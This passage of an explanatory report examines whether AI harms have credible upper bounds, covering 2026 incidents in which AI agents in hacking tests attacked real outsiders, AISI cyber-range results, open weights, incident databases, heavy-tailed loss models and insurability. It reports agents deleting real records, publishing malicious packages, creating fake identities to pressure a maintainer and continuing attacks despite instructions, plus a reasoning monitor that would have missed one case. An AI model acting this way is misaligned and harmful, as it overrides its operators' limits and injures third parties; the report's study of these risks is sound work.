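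A wrong decision about one case, such as whether to grant a loan or how urgently a patient needs a doctor, usually does bounded damage, but small harms add up across many cases. Suppose a lender's AI system handles 500,000 applications a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them. If each of those 5,000 people pays $300 extra to borrow elsewhere, they lose $1.5 million a year in total. If ten lenders of that size use the same system for five years, the total is $75 million. Hardly anyone would sue over $300, and most applicants would never learn that the refusal was a mistake. The lenders lose some good customers, which gives them a reason to look for the fault, but they can't easily tell whether a person they turned away would have repaid.

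Triage errors can be worse, because the harm is permanent. Suppose a system sorts 200 emergency patients a day at one hospital and has a fault that kills one patient in 10,000. The hospital would have about seven such deaths a year, too few to stand out among its other deaths. If 300 hospitals used the system, the fault would kill about 2,200 people a year, more than the explosion of the *Sultana* killed. The system might still be worth using if doctors and nurses working without it would make fatal mistakes more often.

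The lender and the hospital in these examples could survive any single loss, so bounded damage isn't enough for markets to correct a failure that nobody can see. The hours in the estimate become years. To shorten that time, a hospital could have doctors independently reassess a random sample of patients and compare their decisions with the system's. Checking 100 patients would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one in 10,000, so hospitals would have to pool their records to find it.

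## Which agentic and infrastructural uses of AI lack such bounds?

The hospital and the lender could put a number on each part of the worst-case estimate, from the loss per action to the irreversible harm. In other uses of AI, nobody can give a credible maximum for one of these parts, so the total has no credible maximum either, however small the other parts are.

### Agents that can harm strangers

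The shop's refund agent had a key that worked only for refunds of up to $50. A company that gives an agent an administrator's password or an open internet connection sets no such limit. One action can then cause a loss as large as the value of the most valuable thing the agent can reach, and on the internet that includes other people's property. Those people never agreed to the risk and can't change the company's settings to reduce it.

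In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had attacked outsiders. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left controlled test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, and that the incidents caused no reported damage. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its defence, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

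Anthropic has described four incidents in detail, all during hacking exercises. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that it was in a simulation without internet access. In fact the test environment was misconfigured and the internet was open, so the agents did not have to break out. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic gives these consequences:

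- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
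- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after failing to abort its task.

One company lost records, so "no reported damage" is too generous, at least in its case. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for a person watching to step in, but Anthropic found the incidents afterward by searching transcripts of past tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and was discovered only in August.

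### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Nine of the 10 came from 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

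In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. On 28 July, three days after the agents' actions began, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour.

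AISI found no resulting harm, but it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The runs were also connected. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. An estimate that treats each run as an independent accident would not have accounted for this.

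AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, but such an instruction might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and included as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

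An instruction that stops 22 attacks out of 25 is worth giving, but it does not limit the damage the other three could do. The experiment may understate how well instructions can work, because the researchers put this one in a summary of the model's earlier work and not in the user's request. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they acknowledged that real people would be harmed. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, though perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

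### One faulty update, 8.5 million computers

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how widely a single fault can spread when software has a very large number of installations, although it was not an AI failure. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates. On 19 July, the company sent out a faulty file that made Windows computers crash, then crash again whenever they restarted. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres.

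Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had crashed, because most could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Somebody had to fix them one by one, often in person. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online after six days and about 99% after ten. Parametrix, a company that analyses such risks for insurers, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at $500 million.

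Each crash did fairly modest damage, and the fault was live for little more than an hour. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of those computers and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them. The company later started releasing such files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Its shares fell by more than a third within about two weeks, although nearly all its customers stayed. So a very large loss did lead the seller to improve its product.

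But CrowdStrike survived partly because its contracts bounded its own losses and left customers with most of the damage. The estimated loss to the Fortune 500 alone was larger than CrowdStrike's annual revenue of about $3 billion. When Delta threatened to sue, CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability at a few million dollars.

A company that hosts an AI model has the same power to change many customers' systems at once, because it can replace the model for all of them overnight. Many customers may not know they depend on the model, because they bought software from another firm that uses it. A faulty model may also be harder to notice than a computer that won't start. If it controls agents that make payments or manage a power network, it can keep taking wrong actions while everything appears to work. If the network fails, the people who lose power may have bought nothing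 from the AI company.

If an update to a hosted model goes wrong, the provider can restore the old model for everybody as quickly as it replaced it, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their machines by hand. A rollback limits how long the faulty model runs, but it can't reverse payments already sent or restart a damaged power station.

### Models that can break into networks

The uses discussed so far involve accidental damage. Somebody could also use a model that is good at hacking to attack a target, or the model could attack one while pursuing another task. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, with nobody trying to stop them.

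According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, using routes the designers had not planted. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model had first completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network in April. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to last much longer.

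*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists important limits on the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to alerts, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A real company with staff monitoring its network might well have caught the models.

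Even so, the test shows how cheap attempts have become. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs. If real defenders stopped 99% of them, about 60 would still succeed. That success rate is invented, and an attacker would also have to get past the safeguards or obtain a model without them. But the number of skilled hackers an attacker can hire no longer limits the number of attempts.

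An AI-assisted attack on a water or power system could injure many people who were not its target, and nobody can work out the maximum loss from the price of the model or the assets of the person using it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment. It succeeded in 3 of 10 tries.

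Companies that sell such models limit the risk mainly by controlling what users can do with them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and can watch for repeated attempts. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. These controls probably make serious misuse much rarer, but like the command filters that coding agents use, they don't prevent all of it, and what gets through may include the worst case.

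### Biology and weapons

Nobody can switch off a contagious organism that causes harm. In 1977 an influenza strain that closely matched strains from the 1950s began infecting people around the world. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Nobody could withdraw the strain, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

The worry is that a model with strong biological ability could help more people cause something similar, by accident or on purpose. The irreversible harm would then be the part of the estimate with no upper limit. None of the 2026 disclosures described above concerned biology. Anyone who wanted to make a dangerous organism would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and each of these gives others a chance to stop them. The same ability could also help researchers make vaccines faster, so banning it would also lead to deaths.

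Developers can try to build a limit into the model by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this on protein models with published weights and found that it worked, but that further training might undo it. A developer can instead restrict who uses a tool, but this works only if others can't easily rebuild it. AISI has begun testing whether coding agents can rebuild such tools from limited information.

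Weapons differ from other uses because the buyer wants them to do harm. The people they hurt by mistake are third parties who can seldom sue. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which could identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British aircraft and an American one in Iraq, killing three airmen. The death toll from a single mistake of this kind has a fairly clear maximum, the number of people on board. Supporters of AI in weapons argue that better targeting could reduce such deaths.

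Military uses of AI can cause unbounded losses because the other side may respond. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, which sunlight on clouds had set off. He had a few minutes to question the report. If both sides let AI systems respond to each other's moves, those minutes could disappear, and neither side could stop the exchange by switching off its own system.

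### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can switch off a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can download and run a copy. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly, and copies have circulated ever since. After such a release, nobody estimating the possible damage knows when use of the model will end or how many installations to count.

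Publishing a model's weights also removes controls that bound harm elsewhere. The developer can't close an account, send out a correction that everyone must install, or see what people ask a downloaded copy to do. People can train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer's last chance to decide based on new evidence is before publication, so a careful developer would also test what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

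Publishing a model adds little danger if criminals can already buy the same ability. At hacking, the strongest published models have stayed fairly close behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, according to The Decoder.

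If that gap held, a downloadable model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability would appear between roughly March and June 2027, though this is a rough guess. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability, and in a later test Kimi K3, another Chinese model, trailed the leading American ones. Still, defenders who rely on companies' safeguards should probably plan as if attackers could have a similar model without safeguards within months, not years.

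There are still good arguments for publishing weights. Researchers can examine a published model closely, and its users don't lose access if the developer changes its mind. No provider can break every copy with one bad update, as CrowdStrike did to its customers' computers. Victims of an attack can also benefit, as Hugging Face did when it defended itself with a model whose weights were public. For a model that writes poems or sorts photographs, these benefits easily outweigh the risk, since even a permanent release can do only small harm. The case is much weaker for a model that could help somebody start an epidemic, because the developer could never withdraw the weights if it had misjudged the model's safety.

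### Design, limited ability or luck?

None of the incidents disclosed in 2026 caused a catastrophe. The developers investigated them, published what they found and changed their practices, which is how a market or a research community should respond to survivable failures. How reassuring this is depends on why the harm stayed small.

Design accounts for some of the protection against damage. The tests lacked safeguards that ordinary customers have. Anthropic found that those on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filter in its coding product would have blocked two of them. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. However, a new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that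 reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. In AISI's test, much of the protection came from the maintainer and a suspicious member of the public, neither of whom was part of the test's design.

Mythos 5's limited ability also helped, because it tried to deceive the maintainer and failed. That protection is weakening. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, with newer models progressing faster still. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

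Luck clearly mattered in at least one case. Anthropic's research model stopped attacking when it identified its target as real, but it continued the attack in most reruns from earlier points in the same transcript. A typical run would probably have caused more harm to that target.

The narrow goal may have mattered more than any of these. Each agent was looking for hidden data in an exercise, so it had little reason to destroy anything or stay in a system after finishing. Anthropic reports that its models never pursued anything beyond the task. A criminal or a hostile government could give an equally able agent a much worse goal, and staying on task would then no longer protect anyone.

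The number of incidents is also too small to show that the next one will be contained. Counting one each for OpenAI, Meta and AISI and four for Anthropic gives seven. If 35% of such incidents ended in serious harm, the chance of seeing seven in a row that did not would be 0.65⁷, or about 5%. The record is therefore evidence against a risk much above one in three per incident, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of one in five from one in a thousand. The incidents also differ from one another, and the next may involve a stronger model.

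The frequency of these incidents looks less worrying than their severity. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious as the four, although many of those transcripts came from tests with no internet access. AISI is adding finer internet access controls and monitoring that can block an agent while it is running. OpenAI now monitors complete runs and requires new models to pass behavioural tests before staff use them. These measures should shorten the next accident inside a laboratory, but they don't apply to models that people have already downloaded.

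## What do incident databases show about the severity of AI failures?

Seven incidents are too few to show how bad the next one could be. Three public databases hold far more, with records going back more than a decade. They give a rough idea of how severe AI failures usually are, but almost no information about how severe the worst could be.

### The three databases

The AI Incident Database collects news stories and other public documents about AI failures. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. They do not investigate whether each allegation is true.

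The editors count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. They record a case where a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The database therefore misses many of the failures that would show how well people can bound the damage, because good design contained them.

The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It had 1,200 by October 2025, and in September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an entry numbered 1697. The total is probably a little lower, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates.

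The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades the same records, so it isn't an independent source. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model reads the reports on each incident and grades the harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, environmental damage, malicious content and privacy. The scale in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

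The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts an event as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly do so. Language models pick these out of about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the number found as about 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another. The website Globaia put the monitor's total at over 14,000 in mid-2026. It also said the AI Incident Database had over 5,000 incidents, but that seems to be the number of news reports, since several reports often describe one incident.

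OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates incidents, serious incidents and disasters, but the OECD left how to judge seriousness for later discussion, in a passage that beSpacific quotes. In practice, a language model grades each event from three news articles when the event enters the OECD's incident monitor, usually within days, so the grade won't reflect a victim's death a month later.

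### What the grades show

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Of these, 33 were graded negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, so 96% were negligible or minor.

The researchers used grades of each incident's effect on national security as a stand-in for severity, so the grades do not show that self-driving failures are nearly always mild. The fatal crashes of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 each got one of the two lowest grades, while allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its cars' abilities got a higher one.

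Abraham and colleagues also weighted the four grades 1, 3, 10 and 50, giving the 75 incidents a total of 180. Reclassifying just the two fatal crashes as "severe" would raise the total to about 275. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend an injury scale like the one American police use for crashes.

In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) studied all ten of the MIT tracker's categories, using the 1,498 incidents it held in June 2026. They adapted the Gini index, a measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has nearly all of it. Their version replaces people with the five grades and income with the number of incidents at each grade, so the index is high when incidents are concentrated in a few grades. For each category, they combined the counts for direct,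 indirect and inferred harm.

The index was highest for environmental harm, at 0.461, and lowest for malicious content, at 0.359. It measures how strongly incidents cluster in one severity grade, but not which grade, so the high value for environmental harm doesn't show that a few AI disasters do most of the damage. If every incident had the same grade, the index would be 0.462, whether that grade was negligible or catastrophic. Environmental harm comes close to this value because nearly every incident has grade 1, negligible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports only one incident whose direct environmental damage was more than negligible.

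Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index does not mean greater severity. They also measured how far each category's grades shift toward the top of the scale. On that measure, malicious content ranks first for direct harm and environmental harm ranks last.

The plain counts are more useful than the index. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents (78%) have grade 1, and 10 (0.7%) have grade 5. But a language model assigned the grades, and a few errors could change a count as small as ten considerably. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a grade one or two points away from the one a human would give. If the model gave grade 4 to ten incidents that deserved grade 5, the true number of grade 5 incidents would be 20.

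The scale also barely distinguishes between large disasters. A 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, apparently the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, is graded 4 for physical harm. That leaves one grade for everything worse, from a somewhat larger disaster to the end of civilisation.

### Why the records are a poor guide to severity

Incident counts rise when more people use AI, when AI becomes more dangerous, and when journalists write about it more. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that raw counts can't separate these causes. For example, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that incidents in its monitor have grown at about the same rate as AI news in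 general.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and to report the miles they drive, which allows a rare check on press coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month and found a correlation of 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In October 2023, the company Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions, which had numbered six to eight a month, fell to almost none, but incidents in the database rose because the story got so much coverage. Anyone relying on the database would have thought the problem was getting worse.

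Journalists prefer dramatic events, so minor failures are missing from incident databases and the typical AI failure probably looks worse than it is. Companies also keep some large losses to themselves, which makes the worst failures look milder or rarer than they are. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that developers and the companies that use their systems have little incentive to report harm, since they could lose money, damage their reputation or be sued. Some incidents become public only when the company responsible discloses them. OpenAI did so in September 2026 and was setting up a process for staff to report such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Even a company willing to disclose an incident may not know about it, as when Anthropic took seven months to find one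 of its own.

Records can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching records for 2025. Six concerned individual people, but others described whole groups of users, and together the 12 records represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations. The range is wide because a language model estimated it from news reports.

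Li and colleagues note that the databases define an incident as a single event, so they rarely include harm that builds up over months or years. The lender that wrongly refuses 5,000 loans a year would probably never appear in them.

The records also mix very different systems, from 2015 chatbots to 2026 AI agents. In the June 2026 data, the largest group, 567 incidents, involved people misusing AI, and only 314 were classified under AI safety, failures and limitations. Even a complete record would mostly describe older systems or deliberate abuse.

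### Heavy tails

The databases' greatest weakness is that they record severity grades instead of money, because the average loss may depend mostly on a few extreme cases. Losses have a heavy tail when a few extreme events account for much or most of the total. Wealth also has a heavy tail, while human height has a thin one because nobody is ten times as tall as average.

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto used to describe incomes. Suppose we count only losses above $10,000. The share of them that exceed some larger amount x is

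(10,000 / x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.2, a loss ten times as large is about 16 times as rare, but if α is 0.8, it is only about 6 times as rare.

Now suppose a database lists 1,460 such losses. The typical size of the largest is roughly the amount we expect just one of the 1,460 to exceed, which is $10,000 × 1,460^(1/α). This is about $4 million if α is 1.2 and about $90 million if α is 0.8.

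The average loss differs even more. If α is 0.8, losses become only 1.74 times as rare each time their size doubles, so each doubling adds more to the average than the one before, and the average is infinite. If α is 1.2, losses become 2.3 times as rare with each doubling, so the additions shrink and the average is $60,000.

There is a limit to how much can be lost. When the tail is very heavy, the average loss depends on that limit. The table gives some results for both exponents.

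| | α = 1.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $18,000 | $24,000 |
| Typical largest of 1,460 losses | $4 million | $90 million |
| Chance that a given loss exceeds $1 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average loss if none can exceed $1 billion | $55,000 | $460,000 |
| Average loss if none can exceed $100 trillion | $59,500 | $5 million |

Raising the ceiling on losses from $1 billion to $100 trillion, close to a year's world output, barely changes the average loss when α is 1.2 but makes it about 11 times as large when α is 0.8. Bounding the damage from one incident is therefore worth much more if the tail is heavier. A company that has seen only ordinary failures could hardly tell which case it is in, because the median losses are similar.

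With α at 0.8, the average loss does not settle down as more data comes in. Ten times as many records would typically include a largest loss about 18 times as big. An analyst who updated the average every year would see it stay flat for a while and then jump.

### Cyber losses and nuclear accidents

Some other technological failures are better recorded than AI failures, and researchers have estimated how heavy the tails of their size distributions are. Maillart and Sornette (2010) studied how many people's personal records each data breach exposed in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*. They found a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 0.7, which means that large breaches above a given size were only about five times as common as breaches above ten times that size.

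In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest studied American data breaches and preferred a log-normal distribution for their sizes. This distribution can look much like a Pareto tail over the observed sizes, but it falls off faster beyond them and has a finite average. The two distributions differ most for breaches larger than any on record, so the existing data can't easily settle which is right. Both studies also measured breaches by the number of records exposed, and the cost of a breach doesn't rise in proportion to that number.

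Nuclear accidents seem to have an even heavier tail. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, estimated the dollar cost of 175 accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. For accidents after Three Mile Island, they estimated a tail exponent of 0.5 to 0.6, which means that accidents ten times as costly are only three or four times as rare.

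The same study found that the median cost of an accident fell by more than two-thirds after Three Mile Island, while the tail of the cost distribution became heavier. If this is right, the industry got much better at limiting ordinary accidents but did not eliminate the worst ones. The finding about the tail depends heavily on two disasters, one of them in a Soviet type of reactor that had no full containment building, so it may not hold for plants elsewhere. Still, it is a reason not to judge AI safety by whether the typical failure is getting milder.

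Wheatley and colleagues also tested the official severity scale for nuclear events, which stops at 7. Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the top grade. The scale would have had to go up to 10 or 11 to match the cost of these accidents. The MIT tracker's top grade could hide differences in the same way.

It isn't clear whether AI failures are more like cyber losses or nuclear accidents. Software failures caused by AI agents probably resemble cyber losses, because one fault can spread through many copies of a program. However, a data breach can't expose more people than exist. An AI system that helps run a power network might be more like a nuclear plant, where most faults stay inside the protective systems and the rare one that escapes does far more damage.

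### What a clean record can rule out

No AI accident has yet caused a catastrophe, such as a million deaths. If each incident independently has the same chance p of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of n incidents without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n incidents without a catastrophe rule out only rates above roughly 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

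For the 1,498 incidents in the MIT tracker, the upper limit on the rate of catastrophes is 0.2%, or one in 500 incidents. The AI Incident Database has been growing by roughly 450 incidents a year, so at that rate we would expect nearly one catastrophe a year. Most people would find that danger intolerable, and we can't rule it out from the record.

The limit is even looser, at about 1%, for the 314 incidents under AI safety, failures and limitations, the category that matters most here.

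A clean record also can't distinguish between the two Pareto examples. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1 in 1,000,000 in one example and 1 in 10,000 in the other, both far below 1 in 500. To estimate such small chances, people have to extend a curve beyond the data, and the result depends on the curve they choose.

The rule assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, but AI systems are becoming more capable and getting access to more important things. It also doesn't work for an accident that nobody would survive to record.

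### Severities that simulations assume

Without good data, researchers who model the AI industry have to make their own assumptions about how severe incidents are. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies, customers, regulators and investors to study how tests of AI models affect the market. It assumes that 50% of incidents are minor, 31% moderate, 12% major and 7% critical.

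Their critical incidents are about ten times as common as grade 5 financial losses in the MIT tracker. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the scales differ and an incident with little financial harm might have a top grade in another category. Still, a difference this large would affect how a market learns. A simulated market where 7% of incidents are critical has a 94% chance of at least one critical failure in 40 incidents. At the tracker's rate for grade 5 financial losses, the chance is about 25%.

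Companies in such a simulation would probably meet the worst kind of failure early, while real companies might go years without seeing one. The simulation also caps severity at a fixed grade and leaves out the kind of event that might end the market. These limits matter little for the question Dave and colleagues asked, and they present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. The limits would be a serious problem for anyone who used a similar model to argue that markets will correct AI failures.

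### What would allow a real estimate?

The most useful addition to incident databases would be an estimate of each incident's harm in money or lives, updated as the harm becomes clearer. The databases would also have to include every loss above some threshold, say $1 million, even if no journalist noticed it. California's crash reports come closest to this because they are compulsory and come with the number of miles driven. For an AI agent, the equivalent of miles might be the number of actions it takes or the hours it runs with access to live systems.

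A few hundred large losses can give a fairly precise estimate of the tail. The margin of error for α is roughly 2α/√n, where n is the number of losses in the tail. If 1,460 records had dollar values and the largest 5% of them followed a Pareto curve, the tail would contain 73 losses. An estimate of 1.0 would then have a range of about 0.8 to 1.2, too wide to distinguish between the two worlds in the table. With 400 large losses, the range would narrow to between 0.9 and 1.1.

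The AI Incident Database may already list enough incidents to start estimating severity, but it doesn't record what they cost. The harder problem is that developers replace their models every few months, so 400 large losses from similar systems might never accumulate. Researchers would have to pool losses from different systems and check whether the tail of the loss distribution had changed over time.

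Near misses could make up for some of this if the reports explain what stopped the harm. If only a maintainer's suspicion prevented an attack, as in AISI's test, an analyst can ask how often other maintainers would be equally suspicious. The database's rule against recording failures that built-in safeguards contained would have to change, because the estimate depends partly on how often safeguards work. Knowing which model each system used would also help, because a single faulty model could cause many apparently separate losses.

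An excellent record of everyday losses might not predict the worst losses, because those can happen in a different way. Wheatley and colleagues borrowed the term "dragon king" for an event even larger than a heavy-tailed distribution predicts, such as a reactor accident that gets past all the plant's defences. We would learn very little from thousands of mistaken refunds about the chance that someone uses AI to start an epidemic.

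For harms like that, Mengesha and colleagues are probably right that analysts should decline to give a number when experts' estimates span more than a hundredfold or the experts can't agree. Insurers can't always do that, because they have to set a price for a policy or refuse to sell it, and they have few AI claims of their own to base a price on.

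## Can AI risks be insured, and why are insurers excluding them?

In 2025 and 2026 many American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Insurers are experts at pricing risk, but their exclusions don't by themselves show that the damage from AI is unbounded, because insurers also refuse risks that could never cause a catastrophe.

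### When can an insurer cover a risk?

An insurer collects premiums from many clients and pays the few who have losses. This works if the insurer can predict total losses well enough to set a price and can pay them in a bad year. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, turned these requirements into nine criteria in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). The table roughly assesses AI losses against each criterion.

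| Criterion | What an insurer wants | How AI losses compare |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance and separately | Good for one-off mistakes, poor when many clients use the same model |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can pay | Fine for a fare chatbot, unknown for an agent with open internet access |
| Average loss | A moderate, stable amount | Too few claims of any one kind to tell |
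| Frequency | Losses common enough to predict | Many small errors, but few become claims |
| Information | Clients who can't hide their risk and don't grow careless | Insurers often don't know how clients use AI |
| Premium | A price that covers the risk and that clients will pay | Clients want cover, but the right price is uncertain |
| Limits | Enough cover to be useful | Low for users of AI, very low for developers |
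| Public policy | Cover that doesn't encourage harm | Mostly fine, apart from deliberate misuse |
| Law | Cover that the law allows | Mostly fine, though some places forbid insurance against fines |

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied the nine criteria to generative AI in October 2025. According to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, it found three failures, five serious difficulties and only one clear pass. Allen, who works at the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two lists of the three failures. Both include the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information, but the third failure is frequency in one and average loss in the other. Insurers need both frequency and average loss to work out the expected loss, and they have little data on either for AI.

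Allen argues that AI has no stable average loss, citing Air Canada's C$812 loss, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters who used deepfakes of its executives, the $110 million claim against Google over its search summaries, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The largest is more than a million times the smallest, but this isn't a very good argument. Car accidents also range from a scratched door to a burning tanker, and insurers cope because they know how often each kind happens. The four AI cases are also too different to group together, since they are a small consumer claim, a theft, an undecided lawsuit and a copyright dispute. An insurer could sell separate policies for them, but the real difficulty is that it has only a handful of examples of each.

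Insurers also have trouble when they lack information about their clients' precautions. Suppose one shop's refund agent can pay out only $50 at a time and another's can empty the bank account. An insurer that can't tell the two apart has to charge them the same. The careful shop then finds the policy too expensive and leaves, so the remaining clients are riskier than the insurer expected. A shop that has bought insurance may also relax its spending cap, because the insurer will cover the losses. Trout explains that insurers can limit these problems by leaving part of each loss with the client, inspecting the client's precautions and refusing careless clients. HSB did much of this for boilers, but its inspectors knew how to recognize a dangerous boiler.

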